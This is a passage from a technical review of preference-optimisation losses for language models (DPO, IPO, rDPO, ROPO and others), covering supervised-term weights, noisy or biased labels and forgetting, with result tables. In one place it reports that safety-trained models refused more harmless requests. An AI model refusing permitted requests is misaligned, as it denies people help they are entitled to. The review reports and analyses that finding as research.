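(The DPOP formula in the paper puts the penalty outside the sigmoid and subtracts it, which would reward a fall in the chosen response. If this is only a misprint and the code added the penalty, the limit on the average fall at λ = 0.1 was 6.9. That is enough to make a chosen response about a thousandth as likely, so the restraint was weak.)

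### Choosing λ

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Yuan and colleagues tested λ values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, then trained it on UltraFeedback using DPO with a supervised term. The best value on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.03.

| Method | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Held-out pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with supervised term, λ = 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
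| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

HyPO, the paper's own method, ignores the reference model on pairs where that model gives the rejected response the higher probability. The supervised term improved only the length-adjusted score, by 1.8 points, and barely changed how often the trained model gave the chosen response the higher probability. The 1.8 points may overstate the gain, because Yuan and colleagues chose λ using the same benchmark on which they report the result.

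Yuan and colleagues define the supervised term as the log-probability of the whole response, but their code almost certainly averaged it over tokens. They stopped at λ = 0.5 because the weighted supervised loss was then about equal to the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the supervised loss must have been about 1.4 before weighting. That is a normal loss for one token, whereas the summed loss for a response of a few hundred tokens would be in the hundreds.

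This makes the best λ much weaker than it looks. The table below compares three mixed objectives on a 200-token response, assuming that all three average over tokens. (For Llama 3 this is a guess based on its similarity to Iterative RPO, and for Yuan and colleagues it assumes the β of 0.01 from their controlled DPO run.)

| Mixed objective | λ | β | Supervised push at the start, relative to DPO's | Margin at which it exceeds DPO's push |
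|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative RPO | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 29 |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% | 46 |
| Best in Yuan and colleagues' sweep | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3% | 418 |

In Iterative RPO, training can easily reach the margin at which the supervised term pushes harder on the chosen response than the DPO term does. In Yuan and colleagues' best run, few pairs would ever reach the point where this happens. Their result shows that a supervised term with a very small weight did little on general instructions. They give no scores for the larger weights, so we can't tell how much worse those made the model.

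Jian and colleagues also tested DPO with an added supervised loss on the small Qwen 2.5 model. The added loss modestly improved accuracy on GSM8K but brought no consistent gain on UltraFeedback, which fits the pattern of larger benefits on maths.

SPO penalises the gap between the current supervised loss and an estimate of the lowest achievable one. Its formula also penalises the model when g_l is longer than g_w, although the text describes the opposite constraint. On GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 36.3% to 44.3%. DPO then lowered it to 35.4%, while SPO in place of DPO raised it to 49.3%. But SPO ran at more than three times DPO's learning rate, so the supervised term may not explain all of the improvement. Accuracy rose with λ at first and dropped slightly when λ became too large.

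The best λ depends on β, response length, the preference loss and whether the code sums or averages over tokens. Someone who adds the term to an existing DPO run should therefore tune β and λ together, which multiplies the number of runs. Testing Yuan and colleagues' five values of λ with five values of β would take 25 runs.

### The cost of imitation

The supervised term trains the model to imitate every chosen response. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, the preference loss can still teach the model which features to avoid, but the supervised term teaches it to write mediocre answers. In the SLiC-HF experiments, further fine-tuning on the chosen summaries helped far less than applying SLiC-HF to the same human preference pairs.

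When each prompt has one chosen response, the supervised loss also keeps falling until the model gives that exact response a probability of 1. A large λ and many epochs therefore encourage overfitting in the ordinary sense. DPOP avoids this because its penalty is zero once the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model.

Yan and colleagues ran DPO without a supervised term on maths problems, using four combinations of sources for the responses. They found that making the chosen responses more likely does not necessarily make the model better. The table shows the change in the chosen responses' average log-probability per token for a 13-billion-parameter Baichuan 2 model, and the share of its answers that GPT-4 gave full marks on two test sets.

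| Source of chosen response | Source of rejected response | Change in chosen log-probability | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 6.0% | 46.3% |
| Baichuan 2 33B | Baichuan 2 33B | −0.050 | 7.9% | 52.8% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan 2 33B | +0.051 | 4.8% | 47.9% |
| Baichuan 2 33B | Qwen 7B | +0.068 | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen 7B | +0.085 | 3.2% | 39.5% |

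(The paper's combined averages for this model appear to swap the weights of the two test sets, so the table lists them separately.)

The best model came from the only combination of response sources that made the chosen responses less likely. The same combination was also the only one to do this for the 33-billion-parameter model, where it scored highest on MATH and tied for highest on SuperCLUE-Math. It probably worked best because both responses came from the same family of models as the one being trained, so they differed mostly in the quality of the maths. When the two responses came from different sources, the model could satisfy the loss by learning to recognise the source. A supervised term would have made the chosen responses more likely in all four cases without preventing the model from learning to recognise the source.

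## Which losses cope with wrong preference labels?

If fewer than half of the labels are wrong and the errors are random, the sigmoid, squared and hinge losses all still favour the better answer on average. Experiments with flipped labels have not shown that IPO is more robust than DPO. Some losses designed for noisy labels do better, mainly those that reduce the influence of pairs whose labels have very low probability under the model. But their guarantees assume random errors, and these losses can't correct a bias throughout the dataset.

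### Many labels for the same pair

Suppose one answer is clearly better, but each recorded label is wrong with probability ε, the flip rate. Let ρ be the margin in favour of the better answer. A correct label contributes the loss at ρ and a flipped label contributes the loss at −ρ, so the average over many labels is

(1 − ε) × loss(ρ) + ε × loss(−ρ).

For the sigmoid loss, the slope of this average is zero when (1 − ε)σ(−βρ) = εσ(βρ), so σ(βρ) = 1 − ε. The best margin is therefore ρ = log((1 − ε)/ε)/β.

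If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the best margins derived earlier for repeated labels become (1 − 2ε)/(2β) for the squared loss and 1/β for the hinge loss, the latter only if ε is below one half.

At β = 0.1, the best margins are:

| Flip rate | Sigmoid | Squared (IPO) | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 5 | 10 or more |
| 10% | 22 | 4 | 10 |
| 30% | 8.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 40% | 4.1 | 1 | 10 |
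| 50% | 0 | 0 | anything from −10 to 10 |

All three losses rank the answers correctly as long as fewer than half of the preference labels are flipped. Under the sigmoid loss, a few flipped labels even give the margin between the two answers a finite target, which it lacks when all the labels agree.

### One label for each pair

This protection depends on averaging, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a flipped label looks like a unanimous preference for the worse answer. If the model can fit every pair separately, the margin in favour of the better answer in a flipped pair falls to −5 under IPO, to −10 or below under the hinge loss, and without limit under the sigmoid loss.

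A language model shares its parameters across pairs, so it can still average over similar ones. If nine out of ten comparisons favour the more accurate answer, the model can learn to prefer accuracy despite the tenth. To fit the tenth as well, it has to learn something specific to that pair, such as an unusual phrase. Training for more epochs gives it more chances to do so.

The flipped pairs also gain influence as training proceeds. At a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 22, DPO's gradient weight is 0.1 on a correctly labelled pair and 0.9 on a flipped one. There are nine times as many correct pairs, so the two groups' gradients cancel in any direction they share. But the part of a flipped pair's gradient that is specific to that pair remains. IPO also gives flipped pairs nine times the weight of correct ones at its own best margin of 4.

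In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO for three epochs and measured how unevenly pairs contributed to the gradient. The most influential 30% of pairs in each batch contributed a growing share of the gradient during training, while accuracy on validation pairs stagnated or fell. Either pairs with flipped labels or correctly labelled pairs that are hard to learn could produce this pattern, and the measurement does not distinguish between them.

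Theory that assumes training has converged may not apply well to ordinary runs, which stop much earlier. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li) instead analyses a finite number of training steps. It describes how generalisation worsens as the noise rate rises, for a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC.

### How hard a wrong label pulls

IPO limits the margin that a mislabelled pair can eventually reach, but not the pair's gradient, which keeps growing the more the model disagrees with the label. The common claim that IPO limits the influence of such a pair is therefore only partly true. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of −100 has an IPO gradient 21 times as large as at the start of training. Under the sigmoid loss, the gradient can at most double from its initial size, and under the hinge loss it stays constant as the disagreement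 grows. Least-squares methods in general are sensitive to outliers for the same reason as IPO.

IPO's low target offsets some of this by keeping most margins small. If the model has learned a margin of 5 on similar pairs, a flipped pair has a margin near −5 and pulls only twice as hard as it would at the start of training. The danger comes from pairs whose margin has grown well past the target.

A supervised term creates a different problem. On a flipped pair, it trains the model to imitate the worse answer, and its weight λ stays the same however strongly the model favours the better one. A preference loss still trains the model to favour the better answer if most labels are correct, but a supervised term also trains it to reproduce the answers that were wrongly preferred. With two possible answers and 10% of labels flipped, the supervised loss alone is lowest when the model writes the worse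 answer 10% of the time.

The harm from a wrong label depends on how bad the worse answer is. Imitating the slightly weaker of two summaries does little harm, but imitating dangerous instructions instead of a refusal could do a lot. Maths data with automatically checked answers contain few wrong labels, which may be another reason supervised terms work well there.

### Corrections that need a flip rate

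Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, applies label smoothing to DPO. It treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. From here on, let ρ be the margin in favour of the response marked as chosen, and write ℓ(ρ) for the sigmoid loss, log(1 + exp(−βρ)). Then

cDPO loss = (1 − ε)ℓ(ρ) + εℓ(−ρ).

Label smoothing applies the earlier average over many labels to each single label. This gives every pair a finite target margin, which is 22 when β and ε are both 0.1. But if some labels are actually flipped, smoothing adds to their effect. With 10% real flips and 10% smoothing, 18% of the total weight points in the wrong direction, and the best margin on a repeatedly labelled pair falls from 22 to 15.

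Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that cDPO gives a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels. Their robust DPO (rDPO) changes a plus to a minus and rescales:

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε)ℓ(ρ) − εℓ(−ρ) ] / (1 − 2ε).

This works because the loss, averaged over possible label flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct label. Suppose the correct label for a pair would give a margin of ρ. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the loss is as written. With probability ε the label is flipped, which swaps ρ and −ρ. In the average, the ℓ(−ρ) terms cancel, and the coefficient of ℓ(ρ) is (1 − ε)² − ε², or 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(ρ).

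The proof assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of being wrong. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation. For a simplified class of models, they also prove an error bound proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), where n is the number of pairs. Keeping the bound the same as with no wrong labels therefore takes about 1.6 times as many pairs when 10% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

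The two corrections change DPO's gradient in opposite directions. Leaving out the factor β, the weights simplify to

- DPO: σ(−βρ)
- cDPO: σ(−βρ) − ε
- rDPO: σ(−βρ) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1, rDPO's weight never falls below 0.125, so it keeps widening the margin long after DPO has almost stopped. rDPO removes the average effect of the flips, and with it the finite target that they provided. Its loss on a single pair has no lower limit, so training pushes a model that can memorise flipped pairs even harder to do so. Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless report that rDPO coped better than DPO and cDPO with added noise on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data.

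### Corrections that use the model's own margin

Another approach is to treat strong disagreement between the model and a label as a sign that the label may be wrong. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, do this with ROPO, which drops the logarithm from the DPO loss:

ROPO loss = σ(−βρ).

Since σ(−βρ) and σ(βρ) add up to 1, averaging over flipped labels gives

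ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−βρ).

Random flips therefore only add a constant to the loss and scale it down. The minimum stays in the same place for any flip rate ε below one half, so ε doesn't need to be known. ROPO's gradient weight is σ(βρ)σ(−βρ), which is largest when the margin ρ is 0 and falls toward 0 as ρ moves away in either direction.

The table compares gradient weights at β = 0.1, with ε = 0.1 for cDPO and rDPO.

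| Margin ρ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.02 |
| −20 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Suppose the model has learned the right preference, with a margin of 20 on correctly labelled pairs and −20 on pairs with flipped labels. The gradient from a flipped pair is then about 7 times as large as that from a correct pair under DPO, 4 times as large under rDPO and the same size under ROPO. Under cDPO it is about 41 times as large, because the correct pairs have almost reached their target and their gradients are small.

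ROPO's drawback is that it also nearly ignores correctly labelled pairs that the model ranks badly, because they have the same margin as flipped pairs. Liang and colleagues recognise that this could limit learning from clean data, and suggest training on a weighted sum of the ROPO and DPO losses. The exact guarantee doesn't carry over to that sum.

Liang and colleagues also infer that roughly 25% to 45% of preference labels are noisy, because agreement between the dataset's labels, human annotators and two language models ranged from 57% to 76% on Reddit summaries. This estimate is probably too high. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate ε, they disagree 2ε(1 − ε) of the time, so the agreement figures imply error rates of about 14% to 31%. Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in taste rather than errors.

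Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, which discounts suspicious pairs by comparing them with the rest of the batch:

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log( average of σ(βρ)^(1/β′) ).

In Dr. DPO, a very large β′ gives ordinary DPO, and a smaller β′ puts less weight on pairs that the model ranks against their labels. At β′ = 1, the loss is −log(average of σ(βρ)). That average is 1 minus the average ROPO loss, so the same model minimizes both losses over a whole dataset. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 therefore tolerates randomly flipped labels for the same reason as ROPO, though the match is only approximate when training uses small batches.

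Wu and colleagues derive Dr. DPO from distributionally robust optimisation, which usually means training on the least favourable reweighting of the data. They describe Dr. DPO this way too, but their formula selects the reweighting with the highest log-likelihood, the most favourable one for the model. This is better suited to wrong labels, because the least favourable reweighting would emphasise the pairs with the highest loss, including those with flipped labels.

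Wu and colleagues distinguish flipped preference labels from low-quality text in the supervised data used to train the reference model. Lowering β helped with low-quality text because it let the model move further from a poor reference, but it did not solve the problem of flipped labels. When they flipped 40% of the labels in a film-review task, DPO performed much worse than on clean labels, even at a lower β.

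### Experiments with flipped labels

The *CompassDPO* paper has the most useful recent comparison because it includes IPO as well as the corrections for noise. Liu and colleagues' method, CompassDPO, gives a few suspicious pairs in each batch their own smoothing rates, like cDPO with a separate ε for each pair. It also partly caps the highest losses in the batch.

The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained for one epoch on about 27,000 preference pairs labelled for safety, with up to 30% of the labels flipped. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the dataset's chosen response. A separate safety classifier measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to 798 prompts. Before training, the model had a win rate of 40.2% and gave unsafe answers 73.3% of the time.

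| Loss | Win rate, no flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Unsafe, no flips | Unsafe, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
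| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

IPO does not cope measurably better with wrong labels than DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, its win rate is 0.4 points above DPO's, less than the standard error of about 0.9 points. At that noise level, both methods lose about 60% of their improvement over the untrained model. IPO's rate of unsafe answers rises less than DPO's, but only because it starts higher.

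Dr. DPO and CompassDPO are far ahead at every flip rate. But they already led by 13 and 16 points with no labels flipped, and their win rates then fell by more than DPO's, so their lead can't come mainly from coping with the added flips. The original labels may contain many errors, or models may learn more from one epoch with these losses at these settings. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every method, so a better-tuned DPO might close some of the gap.

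For three larger models without added flips, rDPO's win rates were 7 to 13 points above DPO's, while cDPO's were 1 to 10 points below. The cause is again unclear. The ranking could reflect how well each loss handles errors in the original labels, or just how far each model moved in one epoch, since rDPO pushes margins up harder than DPO does and cDPO pushes them up less.

The scores also measure only safety, which a model can improve by refusing more often. In a separate test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, CompassDPO refused more harmless requests than DPO, and Dr. DPO refused even more.

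Another comparison finds no such advantage for rDPO. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained two models for five epochs on three datasets with their original labels, errors included. People labelled two of the datasets, and GPT-4 labelled the third, UltraFeedback. The scores are how often a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the supervised model's, averaged over the datasets.

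| Loss | OPT 13B, original labels | OPT 13B, weighted pairs | Qwen 2.5 14B, original labels | Qwen 2.5 14B, weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.4% | 60.3% | 73.7% | 75.6% |
| IPO | 58.3% | 61.5% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| rDPO | 56.3% | 62.7% | 73.5% | 77.3% |

With the original labels, the three losses differ by about two points at most, and each figure comes from a single run. For the "weighted pairs" columns, Afzali and colleagues trained a small model on 30% of the original labels, used it to relabel the remaining pairs, and weighted each pair by the small model's confidence. This improved the average for every loss by 1.9 to 6.4 points, so the labels and weights mattered more here than the choice among the three losses.

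Like ROPO, this method gives less weight to doubtful pairs, but it identifies them using a separate model already trained on some of the original labels, rather than the model in training, whose margins provide little information early on. For the same reason, CompassDPO starts smoothing individual pairs only after 30% of training.

### When flipping the labels changes nothing

Devanathan and colleagues got a stranger result in their 2024 experiments with Zephyr-7B and Chatbot Arena pairs. They flipped up to 75% of the labels and scored the trained models on MT-Bench. At the default β of 0.1:

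| Labels flipped | DPO, GPT-4 Turbo labels | cDPO, GPT-4 Turbo labels | DPO, human labels | cDPO, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.99 | 6.99 | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| 5% | 6.96 | 6.73 | 6.76 | 6.56 |
| 25% | 7.01 | 6.31 | 6.73 | 6.28 |
| 50% | 7.08 | 6.37 | 6.70 | 6.34 |
| 75% | 6.98 | 5.46 | 6.58 | 5.38 |

DPO scores about 7.0 whether the labels are correct, 50% wrong or 75% wrong. That isn't evidence that it can learn the right preferences from wrong labels. At 50% the labels are random and carry no information about those preferences, and at 75% a loss could recover them only if it were told that most labels are wrong. DPO's score therefore doesn't depend on having learned the preferences. Its gain over the untrained model's 6.75 must have come from something else, such as further training on this kind of text, or from chance.

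Label quality does affect MT-Bench scores in other conditions, though. When Devanathan and colleagues repeated the experiment on UltraFeedback, DPO's score fell steadily from 7.23 with the original labels to 6.40 with half of them flipped and 5.93 with three quarters flipped. Flipping about a quarter removed the whole gain over the untrained model. (One table gives this flip rate as 25% and another as 20%, with the same score.) UltraFeedback has about twelve times as many prompts as the Chatbot Arena set, so the model had many more updates to learn from the labels. The flat scores on the smaller set are therefore better evidence that its labels had little effect on MT-Bench scores than that DPO resists noise.

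cDPO's decline is also hard to interpret, because the paper does not report the smoothing rate. It can't have matched the flip rate throughout. With ε = 0.5, cDPO's gradient is zero from the start, so the model would have stayed at 6.75, yet cDPO scored 6.37 and 6.34 with half the labels flipped. The cDPO scores with no flips are identical to DPO's, which suggests that those rows simply repeat the DPO result.

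Devanathan and colleagues tuned β in only one noisy setting, with 5% of the human labels flipped. Tuning removed most of cDPO's disadvantage there, with DPO scoring 7.08 and cDPO 7.06. They did not tune β at higher flip rates, so cDPO's poor scores at those rates may be partly due to an unsuitable β.

### Errors that do not average out

These experiments all flip labels at random, but real labelling errors often have specific causes. *RE-PO* lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile annotators. Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in the first position and answers from models like themselves, as Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*.

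If the longer answer is better in 90% of pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer has an overall flip rate of 10%, as in the earlier examples. But on pairs where the shorter answer is better, its flip rate is 100%. Averaging over similar pairs therefore reinforces the error, and more data makes the model more confident in it. Setting ε = 0.1 in rDPO doesn't help, because its proof requires the same flip rate on every pair. ROPO and Dr. DPO could make the error worse, because once a model has learned to prefer long answers, these losses give less weight to labels that contradict this preference, including any correct ones that a person has added.

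A label can also correctly reflect an annotator's preference but be wrong for the model's eventual users. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses the case where one group's preferences dominate the training data and the model then serves people with different preferences. Its two methods, WDPO and KLDPO, train the model to perform well across a set of possible preference distributions instead of only the one in the data.

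Correcting a judge's bias requires some information from outside the judge. Xia and colleagues use a small set of pairs that have both a human label and an AI label. Their debiased DPO loss is

average DPO loss on all AI labels − weighted average of [ loss with the AI label − loss with the human label ],

where the second average covers only the pairs with both labels. (The weights adjust for differences in how the two sets of responses were generated.) If the labels on a pair agree, the bracket is zero. If they disagree, it equals β times the margin in the human's preferred direction, so subtracting it pushes the model towards the human label with constant strength.

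In a test on film reviews, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels and then restored the correct ones on a fifth of the pairs. A 125-million-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO on this mixture beat the supervised model 83.9% of the time. Debiased DPO won 93.3%, close to the 96.1% that DPO achieved with all labels correct. This shows how much a small set of trusted labels can help. But they chose the flipped labels at random, so the experiment doesn't test the correction on the kind of systematic bias it was designed for.

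## Which losses preserve earlier abilities?

No experiment so far shows that the sigmoid, squared or hinge loss preserves earlier abilities better than the other two. DPO usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but in some comparisons the model also learned less. Retention seems to depend mainly on how far training moves the model from its starting point, which in turn depends on the learning rate and the source of the training answers. The most direct protection is replay, which means continuing to train on the old skill.

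### What a preference pair does to an unrelated prompt

Suppose the preference data contain only requests for advice, and we want the model to keep its arithmetic. Let h be the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer to some sum, and let g_w and g_l be the same gradients for the chosen and rejected advice. One small gradient step on the pair changes the log-probability of the sum's answer by

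learning rate × s × ⟨h, g_w − g_l⟩,

where s is the strength of the push, which is βσ(−βρ) for the sigmoid loss. Switching to the squared or hinge loss changes s and nothing else. The inner product depends on the model and the two responses. Over a whole batch, the losses weight pairs differently and so can move the model in somewhat different directions, but none of them contains any information about arithmetic.

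A supervised term adds λ⟨h, g_w⟩, which can be positive or negative. Replaying the sum with weight μ adds μ‖h‖², which is never negative. Here is an invented case with ⟨h, g_w⟩ = −1, ⟨h, g_l⟩ = 2 and ‖h‖² = 10, at the start of training with β = 0.1:

| Training step | Change in the sum's log-probability, per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | −0.15 |
| DPO with a supervised term, λ = 0.05 | −0.20 |
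| DPO with replay of the sum, μ = 0.05 | +0.35 |

In this example, the supervised term increases forgetting because imitating the chosen advice interferes with arithmetic. With other numbers it would help, but it reliably protects only the answers it trains on.

A KL penalty on the model's own samples has zero gradient at the start, when the model and the reference are identical, and pulls the model back toward the reference once it has drifted. It applies to anything the model writes, including answers that appear in no preference pair, but only on the training prompts. If those prompts all ask for advice, the penalty protects arithmetic only indirectly.

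### Replay and KL penalties

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in OpenAI's InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning made GPT-3 better at following instructions but worse on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation, despite a KL penalty in the objective. Adding a term that rewarded the model for giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced these declines. When the researchers strengthened the KL penalty instead, the reward fell and scores on two reading-comprehension tests never fully recovered.

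*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that reusing a small part of the safety training data during later fine-tuning helped a model keep its safety behaviour.

Training on general-purpose data is not necessarily the same as replaying a model's original training data. *CapTrack* compared models trained on legal data with models trained on the same amount of Tulu 3, a general collection of instructions and preferences. The general data led to slightly more forgetting in maths and reasoning, but less when the test rephrased its questions. Refusal of unsafe requests also got worse. These models had not learned their original skills from Tulu 3, so the experiment doesn't show that replaying the original data would fail.

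*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes the theoretical case for a KL penalty on fresh samples. It shows that an offline method such as DPO is guaranteed to produce a good model only if the dataset covers every response that a candidate model might write. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs coverage only of the responses that models near the reference would write, because the penalty keeps the trained model near the reference. The paper proposes keeping the DPO loss on the preference pairs and adding a KL penalty computed on the model's own samples. These guarantees concern only responses to the training prompts, so they don't extend to abilities that those prompts don't exercise.

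*Style-Debiased DPO* tries to use KL divergence to bound how much a model's stored knowledge changes. The ideal RLHF model scores at least as well on the objective as the reference model, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most Δr/β, where Δr is its average gain in reward. If stored knowledge changes smoothly with the model's outputs, it changes by at most a constant times √(KL/2).

This bound is weak. The square root is used in place of a distance between distributions that can never exceed 1, so once the KL divergence reaches 2, the bound allows the two models to have nothing in common. At β = 0.1, a reward gain of 0.2 is enough for this. The bound also applies to the ideal model, and according to the paper, a trained model can exceed it.

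### Distance from the starting model

Even so, KL divergence predicts forgetting fairly well in practice. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use. They did this dozens of times with different hyperparameters and measured how much performance dropped on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, which compares several of the model's own answers to each prompt, and had no explicit KL penalty.

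To find out why, they built a toy problem in which a small network learns to label images of digits as odd or even and may forget how to classify clothing. The best predictor of forgetting, whichever training method caused it, was KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task's prompts with the starting model as π_ref. A quadratic in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, a quadratic fit explained 71%.

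This is the reverse of the divergence in the RLHF objective, and the one that EXPO's supervised loss penalises. (The RLHF direction did nearly as well in the toy problem, at 93%.)

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested one offline preference loss, on the chemistry questions. They call it SimPO, but the formula they print has no reference model or length adjustment, so it is a smoothed version of SLiC-HF's ranking loss. The correct answers came from the supervised data and the wrong ones from another model. Training with this loss caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, while training on only the correct answers among the model's own fresh samples caused about as little as GRPO. The source of the answers therefore affected forgetting much more than pushing down wrong answers did.

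The toy problem supports the same conclusion. Supervised training on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting model's predictions forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. But these experiments did not test DPO, IPO or the hinge loss with a reference model, so they can't show whether measuring the margin relative to a reference model reduces forgetting.

*GFT* (2026) reports a similar ordering after training on a specific domain. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model furthest from its starting point and reduced its performance on other reasoning tests the most, while the model trained with GRPO stayed close to its starting point and kept most of its abilities.

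### DPO against supervised fine-tuning

*CapTrack* has the broadest test of retention after DPO, covering seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on 28 benchmarks. Under matched training conditions, DPO lowered scores by about 2.4% to 2.7% on average, and instruction fine-tuning lowered them by 12.7%. These are percentages of the original score, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as 10%.

Some large declines don't show up in the averages. DPO cut multilingual scores by about 9% in some models and made Llama models refuse unsafe requests 7.1% less often. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data improved slightly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions. But its multilingual score fell by 16.4%, so a study using only the first two tests would have reported no forgetting.

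*CapTrack* does not match the methods on how much they learned, however. That matters because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing.

In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) report both improvements and declines for several objectives on the same data. They collected about 4,000 wrong maths solutions from Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct each one with as few changes as possible. The corrected solution was the chosen response and the original was the rejected one. The maths score is the average over six tests.

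| Training | Maths | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 83.0% |
| Supervised, on the chosen solutions | 50.5% | 80.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 84.7% |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3% | 83.7% |
| SPoT-BCE | 51.5% | 85.8% |
| SPoT-BCO | 52.1% | 84.8% |

Unlike supervised training, DPO preserved instruction-following, but it improved maths by only 0.1 points, compared with 3.7 for supervised training. DPO did change the model in other ways. The model's score at Connect4, a board game that was not in the training data, rose from 10.9 to 31.8. Still, we can't tell from the first three rows alone whether DPO preserved instruction-following because it retains abilities better or because the model learned less maths.

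Reward-SFT is the researchers' attempt to isolate the cause. It trains on only the chosen solutions, with the loss

−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) ).

Reward-SFT works like a supervised term whose gradient shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. It preserved instruction-following without using any rejected responses, so Lin and Han conclude that the reference model limits how far training moves the model. In ordinary supervised training, the gradient of a log-probability also shrinks as each token's probability approaches 1, so they overstate the contrast when they describe such training as pushing equally hard however confident the model already is. Reward-SFT also made the model worse at maths, so it has the same problem as DPO.

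SPoT-BCE and SPoT-BCO are stronger evidence. Both add a second sigmoid term that lowers the probability of the rejected solution, and BCO also shifts the threshold during training. They improved maths more than supervised training did and also raised the IFEval score. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, SPoT-BCO gained 2.1 points in maths and lost 0.4 on IFEval, while supervised training gained 1.3 and lost 5.0. The objective with a reference model therefore did better than supervised training on both measures, using the same pairs. These are pointwise losses, though, so the result does not carry over to DPO, IPO or the hinge loss.

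The same experiments suggest that training a model on its own answers does not fully protect its earlier abilities. Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell by 1.5 points after training on its own correct solutions and by 1.8 points after GRPO.

### Learning rate and batch size

Supervised fine-tuning may cause more forgetting in many of these comparisons than it has to. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, revisited earlier experiments in which it had caused severe forgetting. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to use software tools, a setting with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.03 points less than another on tool use and kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities.

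Someone who tunes only for the new task would pick the worse of these two settings. With supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions, the setting with the highest new-task score gained another 2.2 points on that task but lost 7.1 points elsewhere. Stopping earlier wouldn't have solved the problem, because the severe forgetting began early in training.

Joshi and colleagues then compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers. Its teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that has seen the correct demonstration. They tuned both methods to maximize the sum of new-task gain and retention.

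| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

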